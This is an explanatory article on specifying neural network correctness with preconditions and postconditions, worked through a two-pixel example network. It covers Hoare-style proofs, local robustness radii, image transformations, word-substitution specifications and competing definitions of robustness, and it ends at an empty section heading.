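# Specifying neural network correctness with preconditions and postconditions

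## What a precondition and a postcondition say about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Engineers train some networks for tasks where a mistake can kill, such as steering one aircraft away from another or setting a drug dose. A specification of a network is a statement about its inputs and outputs precise enough for a computer to prove or refute. It consists of a condition on the inputs, called the precondition, and a condition on the outputs, called the postcondition. The specification holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition.

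Proofs of this kind belong to formal verification, a branch of computer science that developed for programs written by hand. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) says that research on verification and research on neural networks had almost no connection until very recently, although Alan Turing wrote an early paper on neural networks in 1948 and one on verification in 1949.

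### A classifier as a function

An image classifier takes a vector, or list of numbers, giving the brightness of each pixel, and returns another vector with one score for each label. The network is therefore a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, where n is the number of pixels and m the number of labels. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so a digit classifier turns 784 numbers into ten. The network's answer is the label with the largest score, written class(r) for a score vector r. Albarghouthi assumes that no two scores tie for the largest. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, breaks ties by choosing the tied label that comes first in the numbering.

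Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple function to every sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without a nonlinear function like this, each output of the network would be just a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had.

A network small enough to work through by hand has an image of two pixels, x1 and x2, and two labels, A and B, with the scores

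```
A = ReLU(x1 − x2)
B = ReLU(x2 − x1)
```

At the image c = (0.7, 0.4), the scores are A = ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 and B = ReLU(−0.3) = 0, so the label is A. This two-pixel network labels an image A when the first pixel is brighter and B when the second is. If the pixels are equal, the scores tie at 0.

### What a test set leaves open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, the share of images kept out of training that it labels correctly. Each test evaluates f at one vector, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, and there are far too many possible input vectors to test them all. With 256 levels of grey, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size, while a test set has perhaps ten thousand. Test accuracy supports a statistical estimate of the average result on new images from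 the same source. It doesn't show whether the network labels any particular image outside the set correctly, and the estimate doesn't apply to images from other sources.

Bollig's lecture notes give an example of this, a network with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. With weights of 0, 1 and −1, it computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then uses weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, remarks that it is now less clear what the network computes, and lists three results: 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). All three are within 0.25 of the maximum, so a tester who allowed that much error would pass them. But for (−5, −10) the same weights give about 5.07, while the maximum is −5. The three tests used only positive inputs, so they did not reveal this error on negative ones.

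Large networks can produce such surprises too, even when they are highly accurate. According to *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), even the most accurate networks fail very natural requirements, such as that a tiny change in the input should barely change the output. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that tests cannot give formal guarantees but still calls them crucial for systems whose failure would have severe consequences.

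### The triple and its exact meaning

Albarghouthi writes a specification as a triple:

```
{ precondition }  r ← f(x)  { postcondition }
```

The middle part runs the network on x and stores the scores in r. The precondition is a true-or-false condition on x, and the postcondition is a true-or-false condition on r, which may mention x as well. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, the whole triple means

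> for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)).

Seshia, Desai and colleagues give the same formula in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, with y for the output. "Implies" means logical implication, so for each x, either P(x) is false or Q(x, f(x)) is true. An input that fails the precondition therefore cannot violate the specification, whatever the network outputs.

Research groups use different terms for the same logical content. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), by the organisers of the yearly competition, uses "pre-conditions" and "post-conditions", while *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, uses "input and output specifications".

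For the two-pixel network, a natural requirement is that small changes to c should leave its label alone:

```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }  r ← f(x)  { class(r) = A }
```

The inequality applies to each pixel separately, so x1 may lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 and x2 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Researchers call this kind of specification local robustness, and 0.1 is its radius. Preconditions can also describe other kinds of image change. Here, x1 − x2 is smallest when the first pixel is as dark and the second as bright as the precondition allows. Even then it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is positive, so the label remains A and the specification holds.

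At radius 0.2 it does not, because the precondition now allows the image (0.5, 0.6), for which A = 0 and B = 0.1, so the label is B. This image is a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. Albarghouthi's smallest example is the triple { x ≤ 0.1 } r ← x + 1 { r ≤ 1 }, which fails at x = 0.1, where r is 1.1. The value x = 0.5 also breaks the postcondition, since r is 1.5, but it is not a counterexample because the precondition excludes it.

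One counterexample refutes a specification, but a long search that finds none does not prove it. The competition's organisers make the second point about adversarial attacks, which are programs that search for a damaging input by trial and improvement. A proof has to cover all the allowed inputs, and at radius 0.1 there are infinitely many.

### What changes between a program and a network

The triple is much older than its use on networks. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces this way of reasoning about programs to three articles, by Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare's article, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for the claim that if one assertion is true before a program starts, another will be true when it finishes. The claim is now usually written {P} C {Q}, where C is the program. *FM-Agent*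 (2026) gives the example { x > 0 } y := x + 1 { y > 1 }.

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves that afterwards r < y and x = r + y × q, for all non-negative whole numbers x and y. This includes y = 0, where the loop subtracts 0 each time and runs forever. The proof is still correct because Hoare's notation describes the result only if the program terminates, which has to be proved separately.

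A neural network needs no separate proof of termination. A feedforward network, which passes numbers from layer to layer without looping back, performs a fixed list of operations and then stops. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, do contain a loop, but Albarghouthi notes that the length of the input fixes the number of iterations before the run begins. The triple therefore doesn't need the condition "if the program terminates", and f(x) exists for every x.

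Hoare could find a proof for the division program because every variable in it has a purpose, and the equation x = r + y × q expresses what the loop is meant to preserve. Training a network produces weights that give the right answers on examples, but nobody assigns a purpose to the individual numbers inside it. The network also lacks a full specification to be proved against. Adding termination would have completed Hoare's division specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognising dogs. Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception very hard, if not impossible, to write, and Bollig adds that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Albarghouthi therefore calls full functional correctness an unrealistic goal here and turns to partial properties that people can write down, such as robustness.

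The precondition's role also changes somewhat. In ordinary software, it is one side of a contract between two pieces of code. As *FM-Agent* describes it, the calling code must establish the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition. For a classifier, the precondition mostly marks which inputs the specification covers, because nothing guarantees that the next image from a camera will lie within 0.1 of c. If it does not, the specification does not constrain the output.

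### A proof in Hoare's style

The informal argument for radius 0.1 becomes a proof that one can check line by line if the two-pixel network is laid out as a program. Let d stand for x1 − x2, so that B is ReLU(−d):

```
{ 0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.8  and  0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5 }
d ← x1 − x2
{ d ≥ 0.1 }
A ← ReLU(d);  B ← ReLU(−d)
{ A ≥ 0.1  and  B = 0 }
```

Each line in braces is an assertion, a condition that is true whenever the computation reaches that point. Each step uses Hoare's axiom of assignment. For an assertion to hold after a variable is assigned the value of an expression, it must hold beforehand with that expression in place of the variable. For d ≥ 0.1 to hold after the subtraction, x1 − x2 ≥ 0.1 must hold before it, and the precondition ensures this because x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 is at most 0.5. For the last assertion to hold, ReLU(d) ≥ 0.1 and ReLU(−d) = 0 must hold before the ReLU step. Both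 follow from d ≥ 0.1, since ReLU leaves the positive number d unchanged and turns the negative number −d into 0.

The rule of composition joins the steps. If {P} S1 {R} and {R} S2 {Q} hold, then {P} S1; S2 {Q} holds. The proof of the second step uses only the intermediate assertion R, here d ≥ 0.1, and not the individual pixels. A proof for a network with fifty layers would use the same method with more intermediate assertions. Finally, A ≥ 0.1 and B = 0 together imply class(r) = A, which is the specified postcondition.

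Repeating the steps at radius 0.2 gives d ≥ −0.1 after the subtraction. This bound allows a positive B, so the proof fails, and here a counterexample does exist. A proof can also fail on a true specification if an intermediate assertion leaves out information that the proof needs. For example, the two-pixel network meets the postcondition "A = 0 or B = 0" on every image, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 are never both positive. Suppose an assertion at radius 0.2 gives only a separate range for each score, with A between 0 and 0.7 and B between 0 and 0.1. These ranges allow A = B = 0.05, an output that no image produces, so the proof fails.

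### Stronger and weaker specifications

The step from A ≥ 0.1 and B = 0 to class(r) = A used one of Hoare's two rules of consequence, which allows the postcondition of a proved triple to be replaced with any condition that follows from it. The other rule allows the precondition to be replaced with any condition that implies it. Every image within 0.05 of c is also within 0.1 of c, so the proof for radius 0.1 also covers radius 0.05, with no further analysis of the network. The rule does not extend the proof to larger radii, and at radius 0.2 the specification is false.

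Logicians call one condition stronger than another if it implies the other. This can confuse readers of specifications, because a *stronger* precondition makes a *weaker* specification, one that applies to fewer inputs. Relaxing the precondition or tightening the postcondition makes a specification stronger. Many pairs of specifications are not comparable. For example, neither "The label is A within radius 0.1" nor "A = 0 or B = 0 within radius 0.2" is stronger, since the second covers more images but restricts the output less for each.

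Every postcondition has a weakest precondition, which *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) defines as the most general condition that guarantees the postcondition. The paper notes that proving a triple amounts to showing that its precondition implies the weakest one. For the two-pixel network and the label A, the weakest precondition is x1 > x2. Within radius ε of c, the difference x1 − x2 can fall to 0.3 − 2ε, so local robustness holds for every radius below 0.15. At exactly 0.15, the image (0.55, 0.55) produces a tie, so whether the specification holds depends on the rule for ties.

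We can't expect such a simple formula for larger networks. Each ReLU returns either its input or 0, so k of them can combine in up to 2ᵏ ways, each with its own inequalities. In practice, people writing a specification choose a precondition on other grounds, then use a verifier, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, to check whether the precondition guarantees the postcondition.

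### Specifications that hold for no good reason

Tightening the precondition makes a specification weaker. In the extreme case, no input meets the precondition. P(x) is then false for every x, so the implication is true for every x and the specification holds whatever the postcondition is. The online textbook chapter *Hoare Logic, Part I* includes this as a theorem, with a machine-checked proof that any triple whose precondition is never true is valid.

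A small mistake can produce a precondition that no input satisfies. Suppose that an engineer requires pixel values between 0 and 1, as the two-pixel network expects, but copies the reference image c from a file that stores brightness from 0 to 255, where it appears as (178.5, 102). The precondition then requires x1 to lie between 0 and 1 and also within 0.1 of 178.5. No image meets both conditions, so the specification holds with the postcondition class(r) = A and also with class(r) = B. A verifier would report success on both, with the same message it gives for a real proof.

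Verification researchers say that a specification holds vacuously when it passes a check because its "if" part never comes true. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to Beer and colleagues, who described such formulas in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect them. The standard example, which *LASA* (2025) repeats for hardware design, is the rule that a grant eventually follows every request. A system that never sends a request satisfies this rule vacuously.

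In 2003, Kupferman and Vardi widened the definition so that a specification holds vacuously if it holds and some part of it has no effect on the result. One can test a part by replacing it with "true" and then with "false" and comparing the results. This gives a quick check for the triple. No output can meet the postcondition "false", so if { P } r ← f(x) { false } holds, then no input meets P.

We can test a precondition the same way, by replacing it with "true", which admits every input. If the specification still holds, the precondition was unnecessary. For example, the triple { |x − c| ≤ 0.2 } r ← f(x) { A ≥ 0 } has a sensible precondition that many images satisfy, but it holds only because ReLU never returns a negative number.

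## Choosing which changed images the specification covers

Requiring that a small change to an image not change its label leaves most of the precondition unspecified. Whoever writes it still has to choose a reference image c, the kind of change to allow, a measure of the change's size and a limit on that size, and has to exclude pixel values that no image can have. Seshia and colleagues define local robustness with nearly the same parts: a distance, a bound on it and a set of allowed changes. They note that this set usually contains every possible change, so only the distance and the bound limit the precondition.

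### The reference image

A local robustness specification covers the images near one image c, whose correct label must be known, so most people take c from a labelled test set. If the network already mislabels c, the specification fails without any search for a counterexample, because c is at distance 0 from itself and so meets the precondition.

To check a network on more than one image, people write a specification for each of many test images and count how many hold. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six image classifiers evaluated this way, with 10,000 specifications per classifier. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves the specification.

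Benchmarks, collections of specifications for comparing verifiers, often use a narrower selection of images. For one of the competition's benchmarks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN discarded every image for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network, so the share of these specifications that hold does not estimate the network's robustness on ordinary photographs.

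### The kind of change and the measure of distance

Albarghouthi illustrates robustness with a handwritten 7 from MNIST and two changed copies, one brighter and one with a stray dot in the top left corner, perhaps a drip of ink. Brightening changes many pixels a little, while the dot changes a few pixels a lot. Researchers use different distances for these cases:

```
L∞ distance  =  max over i of |xi − ci|     (largest change to any pixel)
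L2 distance  =  √( Σ (xi − ci)² )           (straight-line distance)
L0 distance  =  number of i with xi ≠ ci    (how many pixels change)
```

For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) have an L∞ distance of 2, an L2 distance of √5 ≈ 2.24 (Albarghouthi's book misprints it as √3) and an L0 distance of 2.

A limit on the L∞ distance, such as the condition |x − c| ≤ 0.1, lets every pixel change by up to the radius. A limit on the L2 distance restricts the sum of the squared changes across all pixels. With a limit of 1, one pixel may change by 1, four pixels by 0.5 each, or all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 1/28 (about 0.036) each. A limit of k on the L0 distance lets any k pixels take any values and keeps the rest fixed.

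Suppose the ink dot turns a single pixel from black to white. The changed image is then at distance 1 from the original in both L∞ and L2. Albarghouthi points out that the precondition "L∞ distance at most 1" also admits the all-black and all-white images, which are clearly not a 7. It admits every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. An L2 limit of 1 is much more sensible because it allows large changes to only a few pixels.

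"L0 distance at most 1" describes the dot most directly. With 256 levels of grey, it allows 784 × 255 + 1 = 199,921 images, few enough to run the network on every one. This quickly becomes impractical as more pixels are allowed to change. With three pixels, there are about 80 million ways to choose them, and each choice allows almost 17 million combinations of grey levels.

The distances also produce sets of different shapes. An L∞ limit gives a box, in which each pixel can take any value between its own lower and upper bounds, independently of the other pixels. An L2 limit gives a ball, and an L0 limit gives many overlapping boxes, one for each choice of pixels to change. Some verification methods can represent only boxes, so they replace the ball with the smallest box around it. For an L2 limit of 1, that box allows each pixel to change by 1, so the set again includes the all-black and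 all-white images.

A specification can also name in advance the pixels that may change. The competition has a benchmark for VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. The benchmark's specifications range from letting one randomly chosen pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change. Fixing the pixel's position makes the precondition a single box, but a proof for that pixel doesn't cover changes to any other pixel.

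### The radius and its units

Albarghouthi's specification for the 7 requires |x − c| ≤ 0.1 for all 784 pixels. In a file that stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, one step is 1/255, so a change of 0.1 is 25.5 steps. Each pixel can move up or down by at most 25 steps, which gives it up to 51 values. The precondition therefore covers at most 51⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹³³⁹. A pure black or pure white pixel can move in only one direction, so it has only 26 values. Even if every pixel of the 7 were like this, the precondition would cover 26⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹¹⁰⁹.

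The precondition as written allows every real pixel value in the range, not only multiples of 1/255. A proof for the whole box therefore covers every image in the box that a file can store. But a counterexample may have pixel values that fall between two grey levels, and rounding them to the nearest level can restore the correct label.

Researchers usually use radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST. For photographs they use much smaller radii, usually written in grey levels. The competition's CIFAR-10 specifications use 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and those for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, use 1/255. Even a radius of 1/255 allows as many as 3³⁰⁷² Images, about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, around a CIFAR-10 image, because each of its 3,072 colour values can take up to three levels.

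Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to withstand changes of a particular radius. The table shows the narrower of the two network designs they list for each case. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Radius | Correct label | Correct label and proof | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
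| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The two CIFAR-10 rows differ in both network and radius, so the radius alone does not explain the drop from 66% to 35%. Part of the drop comes from the lower accuracy of the network trained for 8/255, which mislabels over 40% of the unchanged photographs. Judging whether a radius is too large or too small for its purpose requires separate evidence about the images themselves.

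A radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the pixel values. The competition's traffic sign benchmark, for example, uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The effect of normalisation, which rescales pixel values to suit the network, is easier to miss. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that other code often normalises the images before the network runs, so the network file doesn't record this step.

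Suppose the preprocessing code subtracts 0.5 from every pixel and divides the result by 0.25. A brightness change of 0.1 then becomes a change of 0.4 in the network's input. If a specification for the network without preprocessing sets the limit at 0.1, it allows a brightness change of only 0.025, a quarter of what was intended.

### The limits of valid pixel values

A radius of 0.1 around a black pixel gives the range from −0.1 to 0.1, but no image has negative brightness. The precondition therefore needs a second condition, 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1, and the two together are still a box:

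```
max(0, ci − ε)  ≤  xi  ≤  min(1, ci + ε)     for every pixel i
```

Alberti and colleagues give an example specification with ε = 0.01 in which one line requires the changed input to lie within the valid range and another requires the change to be no larger than ε. Without the first line, the specification would be stronger but no more useful. A proof would still cover all the real images, but a verifier might instead return a counterexample with a background pixel at −0.01, which is outside the valid range.

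Normalisation also changes these limits. With the rescaling above, valid pixels reach the network as numbers between −2 and 2, so a precondition that requires values between 0 and 1 would exclude every image with a pixel darker than mid-grey.

### A true change of brightness

Albarghouthi introduces the specification |x − c| ≤ 0.1 as one about images slightly brighter or darker than c. The condition does include them, but it also allows one pixel to become brighter while its neighbour becomes darker. Most images in the box look like the 7 with static over it. Someone turning a brightness control adds the same amount δ to every pixel:

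```
{ −ε ≤ δ ≤ ε }  r ← f(c + δ)  { class(r) = A }
```

Here c + δ means adding δ to each pixel of c. The images c + δ form a line segment along a diagonal of the box. With 256 grey levels and a radius of 0.1, the segment contains at most 51 images, compared with up to 51⁷⁸⁴ in the box.

The choice of changed images can decide whether a specification holds. In the two-pixel network with c = (0.7, 0.4), a brightness change gives the image (0.7 + δ, 0.4 + δ). The difference x1 − x2 remains 0.3, so the scores and label don't change. The brightness specification therefore holds at ε = 0.2, where local robustness fails. The earlier counterexample, (0.5, 0.6), darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which a brightness change cannot do.

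Since the box contains the segment, a proof for the box also covers brightness changes. But a counterexample in the box does not prove that the brightness specification fails, as the two-pixel network shows. The brightness specification suits someone who wants to know about lighting, and the box specification suits someone worried about sensor noise or a deliberate attack.

Some classifiers fail under a simple change of brightness. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, describe images of a vertical or horizontal white line on a black background. They add a small constant a to every pixel of the images with vertical lines and subtract it from every pixel of the others. If the images are 2 × 2 and a = 0.05, an image with a vertical line has two pixels at 1.05 and two at 0.05, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. The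 classifier adds up the four pixels, divides by 2, subtracts 1 and outputs "vertical" if the result is positive.

For vertical lines the result is 2.2/2 − 1 = 0.1, and for horizontal lines it is −0.1, so the classifier is right every time. But its result depends only on the total brightness, not on the direction of the line. Darkening a vertical line by 0.05 brings the result to 0, and any further darkening changes the answer.

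Random noise would probably not expose this fault, because increases in some pixels cancel decreases in others when the classifier adds them up. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger, in L2 distance, than the smallest harmful change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixels. For an MNIST image, √d is 28. Testing random changes of a given size can therefore make a classifier look much more robust than it is.

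### Clipping

Adding δ to a bright pixel can give a value above 1. One could exclude every δ that does this to some pixel, but an image with one pure black pixel and one pure white pixel would then allow only δ = 0. The specification would cover the original image and nothing else. Cameras and image editors instead clip the value, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1:

```
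xi = min(1, max(0, ci + δ))
```

Clipping changes the result for the two-pixel network only when δ is large. The first pixel reaches 1 at δ = 0.3. As δ increases further, only the second pixel becomes brighter, so the difference between them is 0.6 − δ. At δ = 0.6 both pixels are 1 and the scores tie at 0. When δ is negative, the second pixel reaches 0 at δ = −0.4 and the first at δ = −0.7, where the scores tie again.

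The label is therefore A whenever −0.7 < δ < 0.6. Outside this range the image is completely black or completely white, and the label depends on the rule for ties. Clipping can make two different pixels equal but cannot reverse their order, so B never has the larger score.

### Changes described by a parameter

Brightness is the simplest case of a precondition built from a transformation. In general, a function T takes the reference image c and a parameter θ and returns the changed image x = T(c, θ), and the precondition limits the values of θ. Seshia and colleagues call a step like this rendering, because it turns a description of a scene into pixels. They also describe a car detector whose output should stay the same when objects in the image move or change size. The table lists some common transformations.

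| Change | Parameter | Value of pixel i in the new image |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | factor k | 0.5 + k(ci − 0.5) |
| Shift | distance and direction | value of c at the point that moves to pixel i |
| Rotation | angle | value of c at the point that turns to pixel i |
| Blur | width σ | weighted average of ci and the pixels around it |
| Occlusion | position of a patch | patch colour inside the patch, ci elsewhere |

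Scaling an image's contrast by a factor k multiplies the difference between its two pixels by k, so the two-pixel network labels it A for every positive k. At k = 0, both pixels are mid-grey and the scores tie.

Shifts and rotations also require interpolation between pixels. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a 2026 paper on how a flat scene distorts when the camera's viewpoint changes, describes a method that first finds, for each pixel of the new image, the point of the original image that the transformation moves there. This point usually lies between pixels, so the method takes a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels, known as bilinear interpolation. For example, if a white stroke ends next to a black background and the image shifts by a quarter of a pixel, the last pixel of the stroke can change from 1 to 0.75.

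In these preconditions, all the pixels depend on the same θ, so the preconditions are not boxes. Shifting a vertical stroke moves its whole edge by the same distance. The smallest box around all shifts of up to one pixel gives each pixel along the edge its own range from 0 to 1. The box therefore includes images in which only every other row of the stroke has moved.

An L∞ radius is a poor way to specify rotated images. Rotating an image by 5 degrees moves a point that is ten pixels from the centre by about 0.87 pixels, which can turn a white pixel at the edge of a stroke almost black. A radius large enough to include this rotation would also include almost every other image.

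Some transformations produce so few images that the network can be run on all of them, so no verifier is necessary. Shifts by whole pixels, up to two in each direction, give 25 images. A black patch of 5 × 5 pixels fits into an MNIST image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. But if the patch's pixels can take any values, each position gives a box with 25 free pixels, and running the network on every image is no longer possible.

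### Putting the transformation in front of the network

Most verifiers expect a box as the precondition. One way to give them one is to treat the transformation as extra layers at the start of the network:

```
{ θmin ≤ θ ≤ θmax }  r ← f(T(c, θ))  { class(r) = A }
```

The input of the combined network is θ, and the reference image's pixel values are constants inside it. For brightness in the two-pixel network, the new layer has one input δ and computes 0.7 + δ and 0.4 + δ. ReLUs can also clip the results to between 0 and 1, since min(1, max(0, z)) equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). The precondition is now a range for one number, instead of for the original network's two inputs or an MNIST classifier's 784. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Semantify-NN adds parameters for rotation, translation and colour shift to the network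 in this way, so existing verifiers for distance limits can handle them.

The verifier must be able to process every operation in T, and formulas for lenses or rotations often contain functions that it does not support. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, deals with this by training a second network to approximate the camera manufacturer's formula for blur. This network takes the target's horizontal and vertical offset, the target's intensity and the blur parameter σ as inputs, and outputs a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. A fixed step inserts the patch into a background image, which then goes to the detector. The proof therefore applies to the approximation rather than the formula itself. The study justifies the substitution by describing the approximation error as negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

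When no formula describes a transformation, a network can learn it from examples. One of the competition's benchmarks places a generative network in front of an MNIST classifier. The generative network takes a digit and a short code for a kind of distortion, in this case a shear, which slants the digit, and returns the distorted image. The combined network has 792 inputs, 784 of them for the digit. Each of the 72 specifications fixes a digit and lets the code vary around an average value. The precondition therefore covers the slanted digits that the generative network produces, which may differ from those people write.

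### Enclosing the transformed images in a larger set

The other way to handle a transformation is to find a simpler set that contains all the images T(c, θ) and to verify the network on that set. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) explains that computing the exact set is intractable for geometric transformations and replaces it with a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, both linear in θ:

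```
a·θ + b  ≤  xi  ≤  a′·θ + b′
```

Each pixel has its own constants, but all pixels share the same θ, so the bounds preserve some of the connection between pixels that a box loses. For brightness without clipping, they preserve all of it, because xi = ci + δ is already linear and the two bounds are the same. A box around the brightness changes of the two-pixel image would again include (0.5, 0.6).

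The bounds have to be correct for every angle in the range. Checking them at a thousand sample angles isn't enough, because a pixel might become much brighter between two samples. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* covers the angles between samples by using a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change. If the value changes by at most 0.2 per degree, a pixel that is 0.5 at one angle must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at every angle within half a degree.

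A proof for a larger set that contains every transformed image also holds for the transformed images. A counterexample from the larger set may be an image that no rotation produces, so one then has to search for an angle that gives the wrong label or try tighter bounds.

The competition's MetaRoom benchmark shows how restrictive an enclosing box can be. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor objects, and its specifications cover images from a camera that moves slightly. Each box comes from projecting a detailed 3D model of the room onto the camera image throughout the movement and recording the lowest and highest value of each of the 5,376 inputs. The benchmark's example movements are a rotation of 0.00025 degrees and a translation of a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a working robot moves far more than that between pictures. Verifying larger movements this way would require wider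 boxes, which would contain many more images that the camera could never see.

### Replacing words in a sentence

The natural changes to text, unlike those to images, are discrete. Albarghouthi considers a network that decides whether a film review is positive, and requires the answer to stay the same when a synonym replaces one word. The precondition allows the word ci at any one position i in the sentence c to be replaced with any synonym that a thesaurus lists for it. If the sentence has 20 words with five synonyms each, the precondition allows 20 × 5 = 100 new sentences.

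If exactly two words change, there are 190 ways to choose them and 5 × 5 ways to replace them, which makes 4,750 sentences. A computer can quickly run the network on all of them. If every label is correct, this proves that the network meets the specification, because no other sentence meets the precondition.

When any number of words may change, each position has six options, including the original word, and the total rises to 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sentences. The network receives each word as a number, so Albarghouthi suggests using a box, which gives each position the range from the smallest to the largest number among the word's synonyms. Finding these ranges requires reading each synonym list only once. The box also contains numbers that correspond to no synonym, but Albarghouthi expects the ranges to be fairly narrow because words with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers.

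The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses boxes around whole sentences. One of its two networks detects questions in which a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical queries. The benchmark creates variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. It converts every variant into 30 numbers and takes the smallest box that contains them all. The generated variants could be checked by simply running the network on each one, but the box also covers any other rephrasing whose numbers fall inside it. It also includes points that correspond to no sentence.

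## Stating what must stay the same in the output

The precondition fixes a set of images around c, and the postcondition must state which outputs the network may give for them. Most of the examples so far required class(r) = A but left the source of the label A unspecified. A can be either the label the network gives c or the correct label for c.

### The network's own label and the true label

Albarghouthi uses the network's own label and runs the network a second time to obtain it:

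```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }  r1 ← f(x);  r2 ← f(c)  { class(r1) = class(r2) }
```

Because c is a single known image, one can also run the network on c beforehand and write the resulting label into the postcondition. Both versions are invariance specifications, which require only that the label not change. A correct-label specification instead requires class(r) = y, where y is the label from the test set.

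The true label of an image c and the label the network gives it are the same if the network classifies c correctly. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) defines local robustness only for correctly classified images, so using either label gives the same definition. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) takes y, the label that must stay the same, to be the one with the network's highest score, which may be wrong.

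Suppose that the image c = (0.7, 0.4) really shows a B. The two-pixel network labels c and every other image within 0.1 of it as A, so the invariance specification still holds. If the small changes don't affect the true label, a proof of invariance shows that the network makes the same mistake on every image in the box. The correct-label specification fails because the network mislabels c.

A constant classifier meets every invariance specification, at any radius and for any kind of image change, without using the image. For example, if a network returns the scores (1, 0) for every image, then class(f(x)) = class(f(c)) for any x and c. *Cascading Robustness Verification* measures a network's robustness on a dataset as the share of inputs that a verifier certifies as robust, and by that measure the constant classifier scores 100%. Certified accuracy also requires the predicted label to be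 correct, so a network that outputs 7 for every MNIST image scores only about 10%.

Images that arrive once a network is in use have no labels, but invariance specifications are still useful for them because they don't require labels. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, therefore require that certification not depend on the true label. Their networks check each new image and give no answer if the check fails. Passing the check shows that a small change to the image could not have altered the answer, but test accuracy is still needed to estimate how often the answers are right.

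### Four definitions of robustness

A postcondition can also restrict the scores themselves. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions, all with the precondition |x − c| ≤ ε:

```
classification robustness           class(f(x)) = y
strong classification robustness    f(x)y > η
standard robustness                 ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ δ
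Lipschitz robustness                ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ L · |x − c|
```

Here f(x)y is the score of the true label y, and η is a threshold that this score must exceed. The double bars denote a distance between two score vectors. In the examples below, this distance is the largest change in any one score. Standard robustness limits it to δ. Lipschitz robustness limits it to L times the change in the image, so an image very close to c must have scores very close to those of c. Both properties compare images only with c. A bound on all pairs of images would be a relational specification.

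Within radius 0.1 of c, the two-pixel network's score A lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and its score B stays at 0. A is 0.3 at c, so neither score differs from its value at c by more than 0.2, and standard robustness holds with δ = 0.2. Neither score ever changes by more than twice the largest pixel change, so Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 2.

The constant classifier satisfies the last two definitions with δ = 0 and L = 0. These definitions restrict the scores more tightly than a label does, but neither uses the true label.

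The value of δ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. If the last layer of the two-pixel network multiplied both scores by 10, every label would stay the same, but δ would have to rise from 0.2 to 2. Casadio and colleagues consider L the hardest of these numbers to interpret because it relates a distance between images to a distance between scores. They ask what it would mean for the output to change at most twice as much as the pixels.

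### Which definition implies which

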